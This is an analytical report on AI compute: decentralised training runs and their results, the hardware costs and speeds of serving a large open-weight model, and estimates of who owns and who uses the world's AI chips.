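Most of the 330 outside machines that took part had consumer graphics cards, and only about 60 could participate at once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of theoretical chip capacity, the system processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Its training loss was slightly higher than that of a centralised reference run. That run used the same restricted design and the same partial averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of the compression.

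Avraham and colleagues emphasise that no single party ever holds all the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further with a design meant to stop anyone from extracting them. Such a model would be neither open-weight nor under one company's control. Pluralis, however, could have assembled the complete Pluralis-8B model itself, because it ran every machine in the first and last stages and four in each stage between them.

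### The models so far

Volunteers have trained models together for some years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* cites a run that took volunteers 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. Runs from the past two years are far larger.

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers. Up to 14 approved groups took part, each with eight H100s. They computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about 8 minutes synchronising. Nous Research followed with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, using a different method that exchanges compressed updates after every step.

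Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, but each group needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than most individuals have. Its developer, Covenant AI, coordinated the run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors. A validator program checked whether each group's update lowered the loss on a small sample of text, and penalised groups whose updates lowered the loss more on random data than on their assigned data. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, and an average of 16.9 groups took part in each round.

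The table compares these models with two trained in conventional clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the models under the same conditions. The compute figures for Consilience, Covenant, K2 and Llama 2 were calculated with the 6ND rule.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
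|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | Internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | – |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
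| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Consilience did no better than guessing, despite using almost five times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as a test of whether training over slow connections was possible and announces a move "from provability to performance".

Covenant-72B is a much stronger result. It slightly beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU with little more than half the compute, but trailed it on some other tests. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 to Llama 2's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison is loose because the models' training data differed. Llama 2 was also nearly three years old by then. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged Covenant-72B impressive but far from the frontier, noting that it used about 160 chips, while frontier models use tens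 or hundreds of thousands.

The run also lost little time to communication. Groups computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. An earlier progress note, Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, reported a similar communication overhead of 6 per cent.

Ordinary internet connections may not have been fast enough. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But with 20 groups, each would have to download nearly 40 gigabytes of updates per round, which takes about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The reported 70 seconds fits a speed of 500 megabytes per second, eight times faster, so the paper may have the wrong units. If so, the participants' connections were closer to those of a datacentre than to those of a home.

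No larger run seems to have finished since. Covenant AI left the Bittensor network soon after announcing the model, and a project called Teutonic took its place. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* quotes the organiser's promise: "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) treats the plan as a bet that the network's reward system matters more than the people who built it. The model the project has released is much smaller, with 10 billion parameters, and is described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

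### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In reinforcement learning, much of the work is running the model to generate attempts at tasks. The machines doing this do not need to exchange gradients with one another. They send their attempts to the training machines as text, which takes very little space, and download new weights from time to time. They can use weights two to five updates old, so they keep working while the next version arrives.

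Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with more than 800 machines. The model has 32 billion parameters, so at two bytes per weight it takes up 64 gigabytes and needs about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. Waiting for that download at every step would be impractical, but it is manageable in the background.

Prime Intellect also discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, because identical scores did not show which approach was better. It therefore had to generate more attempts for every update. According to Epoch AI, the scattered machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as the ones that did the training.

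However, Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Decentralised reinforcement learning can improve a model that someone else has already trained at great expense, so it depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2.

### Could these projects reach the frontier?

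Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that decentralised training is a third competitor in a race usually described as one between the United States and China. Past growth gives this some support. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training had recently grown about 5-fold a year. In December 2025 the largest decentralised runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than its estimate for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold a year:

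log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, presumably from unrounded figures, which would mean the middle of 2031.

So far, 2026 has not followed the trend. Twenty-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ operations by now. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³, within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest runs of 2025, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1. One year with so few runs is weak evidence, but catching up by 2031 would now take even faster growth.

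Bandwidth is probably not the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only the simplest techniques. If it had sent only a quarter of its numbers, at 4 bits each, the same links could have supported a model eight times larger. A larger model also needs proportionally more data, so the training run could have used about 64 times the compute. Epoch AI estimates that streaming could add another factor of four. Together, these gains would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B has since used much stronger compression than this estimate assumes.

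Gathering enough chips is harder. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant's training run imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. Epoch AI put Microsoft's Atlanta site at about 3 × 10²⁰, some 4,000 times as much. Epoch AI had described the gap as only 300-fold because its figure for Covenant's network is more than ten times the average calculated here.

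To judge how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network pays the people who run it, and its infrastructure is worth about $30 billion. The same money would build roughly a gigawatt of AI datacentre capacity, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would have been at the frontier in December 2025. Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train models, so the comparison only indicates how much investment a decentralised network can attract.

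From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. It expects the current growth rate of 20-fold a year to last three to six years, but at that rate the runs would reach that limit in one to three. Growth would then have to slow before the projects caught up with the frontier, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that they are unlikely to do so this decade.

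A project that can pay the market price for chips could get more training out of each by renting them in one datacentre instead of using scattered ones. Decentralised projects therefore need chips that are idle or unusually cheap, or contributors with another reason to take part, such as hoping that a digital currency will rise in value. Epoch AI expects these projects to produce larger open models, even if they never match the leading developers, and to limit how much of AI training governments can regulate through large datacentres.

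### Pooling Europe's datacentres

Governments that want to combine existing datacentres are better placed, because the chips are already in large clusters and the links between them can be fast. If Europe's roughly 123,000 H100-equivalents all ran at 30 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, the rate Epoch AI assumed for Microsoft's Atlanta site, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is more than a thousand times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and comparable to the estimate for training Grok 4. It is an upper limit, because the chips have many owners and are needed for other work.

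In their July 2026 study for RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele explain why several sites may be easier to power than one. Utilities are more willing to commit electricity to smaller sites than to a single site of several gigawatts, and developers can apply for grid connections in several countries at once. Distributed training also makes it easier for datacentres to reduce demand when the grid is short of power. Governments could organise a joint project through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which already runs shared European supercomputers.

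The study recommends that the EU map spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, approve a list of sites in advance and align national permit rules. It also recommends clearer rules on moving training data between member states.

None of this would close Europe's gap with the United States, which had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. If all the confirmed and likely projects go ahead, Europe will have about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think Europe is behind in frontier AI mainly because of a lack of European capital.

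## Why running a model can be spread across many machines

Training a model on scattered chips is hard because every copy has to incorporate the weight updates from the others. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so two copies of Kimi K3 on different continents can answer questions without ever exchanging data.

### How a model writes an answer

A model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes many of the prompt's tokens at once and stores intermediate results in a cache. In the second, called decoding, it must generate tokens one at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The cache saves it from reprocessing the whole text for each new token.

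*Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by the small hosting company Umans, explains that the two phases strain different parts of the hardware. During prefill, the chips use each weight they fetch from memory for many tokens, so their computing speed limits how fast they work. When they decode for a single user, they fetch each weight to produce just one token, so they spend most of their time waiting for memory.

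Neither phase depends on other requests, so a host can put copies of a model wherever it has chips, send each request to a free copy, and add copies as demand grows. The network only has to carry text, which takes up about 4 kilobytes per thousand tokens. Hosts prefer to send a follow-up question to the copy that already holds the conversation's cache, but any other copy can rebuild the cache from the text.

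Separate copies of a model can be far apart, but the chips that share one copy should be close together because they need fast links. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, describes linked Apple desktops running Kimi K2, the one-trillion-parameter predecessor of Kimi K3. They produced 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 once each machine could read the others' memory directly. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of dividing Kimi K3 among servers. Communication took 89 per cent of the time on average, and the slowest arrangement took almost sixteen times as long as the fastest.

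### Fitting the model in memory

A machine's memory must hold the weights and the cache. Most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 4 bits, or half a byte, each. If all of them did, the total would be:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI uses 4 bits per weight only for the experts that the model selects from. The shared experts and the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, keep 16 bits.

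K3's cache is small for such a large model. In 69 of its 93 layers, the cache stays the same size however long the text is. The other 24 layers each store about 576 numbers per token. At one byte per number, a conversation that fills K3's limit of about a million tokens needs roughly 14.5 gigabytes for those 24 layers and less than half a gigabyte for the other 69.

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes of memory. Spheron, which rents out chips, calculates that K3 leaves about 743 gigabytes free, enough for at most 50 conversations of the maximum length or many more short ones. Eight of the slightly older B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short of holding the weights, so K3 needs sixteen of them. Another rental company, Hyperstack, ran the model on 32 H100s for $64 an hour.

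### The speed limit for one user

To produce a token for one user, the chips must read every active weight from memory once. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would come to 52 gigabytes if all of them used 4 bits. The true figure is higher because of the parts stored at 16 bits. According to the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), each expert that the model can choose has three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or about 33 million in all. The model uses 16 such experts in each of 92 layers:

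16 × 92 × 33 million ≈ 48.6 billion weights, or 24 gigabytes at 4 bits

The other 55.4 billion active weights take 111 gigabytes at 16 bits. A machine running K3 therefore reads about 135 gigabytes per token, plus the cache. The table applies the formula to several machines, using smaller models for the gaming card and the phone.

| Machine | Model | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
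|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Nvidia GB300s | Kimi K3 | 4,608 GB | 128 TB | 135 GB | 950 |
| 8 Nvidia B300s | Kimi K3 | 2,304 GB | 64 TB | 135 GB | 470 |
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K3 | 2,048 GB | 3.3 TB | 135 GB | 24 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 billion parameters, 4-bit | 32 GB | 1.8 TB | 16 GB | 110 |
| High-end phone (typical figures) | 4 billion parameters, 4-bit | 12 GB | 0.07 TB | 2 GB | 35 |

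Real systems run well below these limits. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, reports 118 tokens per second for one user on sixteen GB300s, an eighth of the limit. At that speed each layer takes about 90 microseconds, and part of that time is used to exchange partial results between chips.

Speculative decoding raised the speed to 370 tokens per second. A small draft model predicts the next seven tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass. K3 accepted an average of 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and similarly predictable tasks, and 2.6 on tasks such as creative writing. The ceiling in the table applies to passes through the model, so a system that gets several tokens from each pass can in principle exceed it.

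In a test that MindStudio describes, four Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each ran a version of K3 compressed to 817 gigabytes. They produced 14.7 tokens per second, which is fast enough to read along with, but processed prompts at only 238 tokens per second, so a 100,000-token prompt would take seven minutes. Apple has stopped selling the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio, according to *Running 100B+ Parameter Models on Mac Studio* (2026), which describes a shortage of memory chips.

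Hobbyists have proposed and tried cheaper hardware. A Hugging Face forum post suggests an old server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and predicts 3 to 6 tokens per second. It assumes K3 reads 25 gigabytes per token, which matches the size of the chosen experts alone. K3 must also read its 16-bit parts, so the server, which reads 300 to 340 gigabytes per second from memory, could produce at most 2.5 tokens per second unless its owner compressed those parts too. Another Hugging Face user ran K3 on a laptop by reading 17 gigabytes of expert weights from disk for every token. A fast laptop disk typically reads 6 gigabytes per second, so that step alone takes almost three seconds per token.

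### Making models smaller

Quantisation, the rounding that shrinks messages in low-communication training, can also shrink a model's weights. This saves memory and raises the maximum speed. Moonshot AI applied 4-bit rounding to K3 during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it. Rounding the weights further after training does more damage.

Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, measured how often the top-ranked next token in its versions of K3 is the same as in the original. An 861-gigabyte version, averaging about 2.5 bits per weight, matches the original 90 per cent of the time. A 594-gigabyte version, at about 1.7 bits, matches it 79 per cent of the time and is still too big for a 512-gigabyte desktop.

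The method of rounding matters as much as the number of bits. Unsloth's smallest version has a perplexity of 2.6, compared with 1.5 for the original. A slightly larger version by someone else reached 55. Unsloth has an interest in that comparison, but the difference is very large. Agreement on single tokens only roughly indicates how useful a version is, because a different token is often just as good, and one bad token early in a long task can spoil the rest.

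Distillation produces a smaller model by training it on the outputs of a larger one. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on outputs from its much larger R1, and that model scored 62 per cent. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one gaming graphics card.

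### From the frontier to a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The small models matched the results that the best models had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier, depending on the test. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier.

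The practical delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The measurement is also more than a year old, and Epoch AI had not listed a newer one by late November 2026. The measurement relied mainly on questions with short answers and people's preferences between chatbots, so it is weak evidence about tasks that take an agent hours and hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a home machine's limited memory and slow prefill matter much more.

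Models that run on phones take longer to catch up. The investor Tunguz counts 23 months between GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model that runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Tunguz puts the delay for laptops at three to four months, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's more systematic comparison.

### Why busy servers are cheaper

A machine decoding for one person reads 135 gigabytes of K3's weights to produce each token. If many people are waiting, it can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for each of them. This is called batching, and it is the main reason a large host can run the same model far more cheaply than a private owner.

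The saving is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, because different tokens need different experts. If every token in a batch of B chose its 16 experts at random, the share of each layer's 896 experts that the batch used would be:

1 − (1 − 16/896)^B

For one token this is 1.8 per cent, and for 256 tokens it is 99 per cent. Processing a batch of 256 therefore means reading nearly all 1.56 terabytes, but that is only about 6 gigabytes per token, 22 times less than for a lone user. Larger batches add little to the total reading, so the machine time per token keeps falling until computing or the users' separate caches become the limit.

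Users pay for this in speed. Eight B300s need at least 24 milliseconds to read 1.56 terabytes, so each of the 256 users gets at most 41 tokens per second. The server as a whole could produce about 10,500, compared with a ceiling of 470 for one person. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured the same trade-off on coding tasks in August 2026:

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for each chip | Cost per million tokens |
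|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | $0.08 |
| 50 | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| 100 | 4,051 | $0.15 |
| 200 | 2,027 | $0.31 |

These figures count input and output tokens together. Input is much cheaper to process, so the figures are far below the cost of output alone. They are also based on a chip cost of $2.26 an hour, the rate for a hyperscaler that owns its hardware.

A lone user pays much more per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.31 an hour, so sixteen cost about $37 an hour. At 118 tokens per second, one person would generate 425,000 tokens in that hour, at $87 per million. Speculative decoding would cut this to $28. Moonshot sells K3's output for $15 per million tokens, and its customers pay nothing when they are idle.

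The most detailed public account of a large serving system comes from DeepSeek, which published a day's figures from February 2025. AiNews reports that the company's V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 227 servers, with eight H800 GPUs each, and on 278 at the peak. In 24 hours they processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* puts the average output at 14,800 tokens per second for each server generating text and 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user; each of these servers was therefore generating about 700 answers at once.

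The formula shows how much batching contributed. Generating one token with DeepSeek-V3 requires reading about 37 gigabytes of weights, at 8 bits each. A server with eight H800s can read about 27 terabytes per second, so it could generate at most 720 tokens per second for a lone user. With batching, DeepSeek's servers averaged twenty times that rate.

The day's computing cost $87,072 at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 if it had charged R1's full price for every token, a theoretical profit of 545 per cent of costs. Its actual revenue was lower, partly because V3 was cheaper and much of the use was free. Even so, on these figures a large host's prices are well above its costs.

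Large hosts get some of this advantage by spreading one copy over many servers. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* explains that DeepSeek distributed the experts across servers to increase the batch size. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more closely linked chips. However, larger systems are not always cheaper per token. When SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a rack-scale system of GB300s cost less than half as much per token as B300 servers at 111 tokens per second per user, but one and a half times as much at 151.

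### Who hosts open-weight models

Many hosts compete to run the same open-weight model. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* lists 22 hosts for Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model. For 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month, they charge from $204 (Io Net) to $315 (Together). Moonshot and seven other hosts charge $263.

Prices for K3 vary more. At one reading, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page listed hosts charging between $9.60 and $18 per million output tokens, compared with Moonshot's $15. Speed accounts for some of the difference. Fireworks, an American host, charges $22.50 for a faster K3 service, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Fast*.

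K3 has fewer independent operators than sellers. Microsoft offers K3 in its catalogue, but its *FW Kimi K3* page warns that Fireworks runs the service and that customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems. Umans runs K3 partly on machines rented from Amazon. Customers can also rent a private copy of K3 from CoreWeave, which runs it on its GB300 racks and bills by the chip-hour.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports more than 60 providers on OpenRouter. Traffic on the platform gives some idea of demand. In mid-2026, open-weight models produced 69 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026). This share does not apply to the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, while many customers of closed models buy directly from the developer. Tunguz acknowledges that open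 models still account for only a fraction of all inference.

### Agents and the pull of the datacentre

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, use far more tokens than people chatting with a model do. By early 2026 they generated over half of the output on OpenRouter, according to Dataconomy. At each step an agent typically resends its instructions and earlier work to the model, along with the latest results, so the model processes much more text than it produces.

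Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps and sends an average of 50,000 tokens each time, or 5 million in all. Moonshot AI finds more than 90 per cent of coding input already in its cache, and charges $0.30 per million tokens for that part and $3 for the rest. At exactly 90 per cent, the agent's input costs $2.85. The four Mac Studios would need 35 minutes just to read the 500,000 new tokens, even if they had cached all the others. A user running ten agents at once would have to wait much longer or use much more hardware.

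Falling prices weaken this pull for simpler tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because smaller models keep improving. A task that needs a datacentre this year may soon run on a laptop. So far, though, developers who want to save money have mostly switched models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes them moving easier work from expensive closed models to cheaper open ones, which still run on a host's servers.

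Hosts may not be able to meet all the demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power. Shortages like this give heavy users a reason to get their own copy of a model.

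Agents also make a private copy of a model easier to justify, because they can keep it in constant use. Renting 32 H100s from Hyperstack costs $64 an hour, which would buy about 4.3 million output tokens from Moonshot. To match that, a private copy would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens per second around the clock, or somewhat fewer counting the savings on input. One person would use far fewer, but a company with hundreds of agents might use that many. The company would control its own copy of the model, though probably on chips in someone else's datacentre.

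## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, mostly from large cloud companies, several of which build competing models. A claim about how much compute a company "has" can therefore refer to the chips it owns or the chips it uses. For example, Colossus 1, a datacentre in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which SpaceX has owned since it took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, so Anthropic now decides which models to train or run there.

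A chipmaker decides who gets new chips and at what price, but has little say in how buyers use them. The buyer can rent them to other companies, which choose what to run on them until their contracts end. In a large company, managers outside the AI lab may decide how the chips are used. Google DeepMind, for example, mostly uses chips owned by Google, whose management decides how many go to the lab and how many to advertising, search and cloud customers.

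### Who owns the chips

Companies rarely publish an inventory of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, as described in its *Methodology*. It counts Google's own chips (TPUs) as owned by Google, Amazon's Trainium chips as Amazon's, and Huawei's chips as Chinese-owned.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its datacentre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025 this gives Microsoft about 21 per cent, Meta 13, Amazon and Google 9 each, and Oracle 7 to 8. These companies also pay less per chip, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. If they make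 up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the correction is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at a half and d at 10 per cent, they get about 6 per cent more chips than their spending suggests.

Epoch AI found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 per cent of tracked compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs provided almost 4 million of those.

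The estimates count chips when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. They leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and those from Cambricon, a Chinese maker that Epoch AI now includes in its sales figures. Epoch AI cannot break down the ownership of about a sixth of the total, which includes chips held by dozens of smaller cloud companies. In April 2026 it removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total, after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

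China's share depends heavily on what one counts. Epoch AI puts it at just over 5 per cent, or about a million H100-equivalents, less than any of the four largest American owners. This estimate excludes chips smuggled past American export controls, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million. Adding them would raise China's share to between 7 and 13 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures electrical power instead of computing capacity and gives 11.5 per cent. Measuring by power raises China's share because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. None of these figures includes chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

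The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and the hyperscalers' share may not have kept rising since. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to customers outside its top five grew faster than its sales to the top five. SpaceX's two Memphis sites grew from about 550,000 H100-equivalents to 1.4 million by mid-2026.

### How concentrated is ownership?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten companies with equal shares. The table shows the index calculated from rounded Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

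| Owner | H100-equivalents, millions | Share, per cent | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |

These seven add up to about 1,270. The other 21 per cent of the compute would add almost nothing if many small companies owned it. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, is probably the sixth-largest owner. If the remaining owners were all as big as CoreWeave, they would add about 90. The index therefore lies between 1,270 and 1,360, about what it would be if seven or eight owners had equal shares. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so ownership of AI compute is moderately concentrated by that standard.

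That result is a poor guide to how easily an outsider could get enough chips for a frontier training run. Meta had no cloud business in 2025 and kept its chips for itself, and Google uses about half of its own. The index also credits Colossus 1 to SpaceX, although Anthropic uses it, and treats a million chips in one datacentre the same as a million spread across fifty.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20 to 30 per cent, and the labs inside Google and Meta for roughly another 15.

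Much of the remaining compute runs systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta's recommendation systems are themselves large models, and outside analysts thought they used about half of the company's AI chips in mid-2025. Smaller developers, hosts of open-weight models, and work on images, biology and robotics probably use much of what is left, though Epoch AI did not attempt a full breakdown.

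Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives firmer estimates, covering research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and estimates of the lab's share |
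| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo putting Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and estimates of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about the Memphis sites |

The figure for Google DeepMind shows how much judgement goes into these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with about 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation at Google. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35 per cent of the cloud half, mainly to answer business customers' requests, and 57 per cent of the internal half:

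3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

The range is so wide because the two guesses could easily be wrong by a third or more. Anthropic's figure has a different weakness because it relies on an estimate that a rival wrote for its own investors.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million sold were running by the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, in which case the five developers used 38 per cent. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and the share would be 51 per cent. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which are based on chips sold, so the five probably used less than half, though not by a wide margin.

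The split between building models and running them is clearest for OpenAI, which used about half its compute for research and training in 2025 and the other half for inference. Research and training took a larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that most of that compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. For DeepMind, Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that training takes 40 per cent of all Google's compute, but finds this hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half its compute goes to its cloud business.

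OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI imagined that OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's compute and kept up that pace:

20 per cent × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84 per cent after five years

Well before then, they would run short of other users to outbid and could grow only as fast as factories made chips. So far, their 2026 spending fits the faster path. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute this year, triple its 2025 total. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, according to its prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), compared with about $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

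### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing across the industry. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion, while the next largest buyer, Microsoft, has $70.9 billion. These totals mix minimum payments with upper limits, so they overstate what OpenAI and Anthropic must pay.

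Anthropic's cloud contract terms are public because it is preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the latest minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the conditions. OpenAI has made no such filing, but *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) and *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) cover two of its recent deals.

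| Tenant | Supplier | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | The Stargate datacentres |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Cloud services, agreed in October 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | Lease of a campus |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts | AMD chips for six years |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | Owed even if Anthropic uses less |
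| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, but either side can leave early |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036, owed even if Anthropic uses less |
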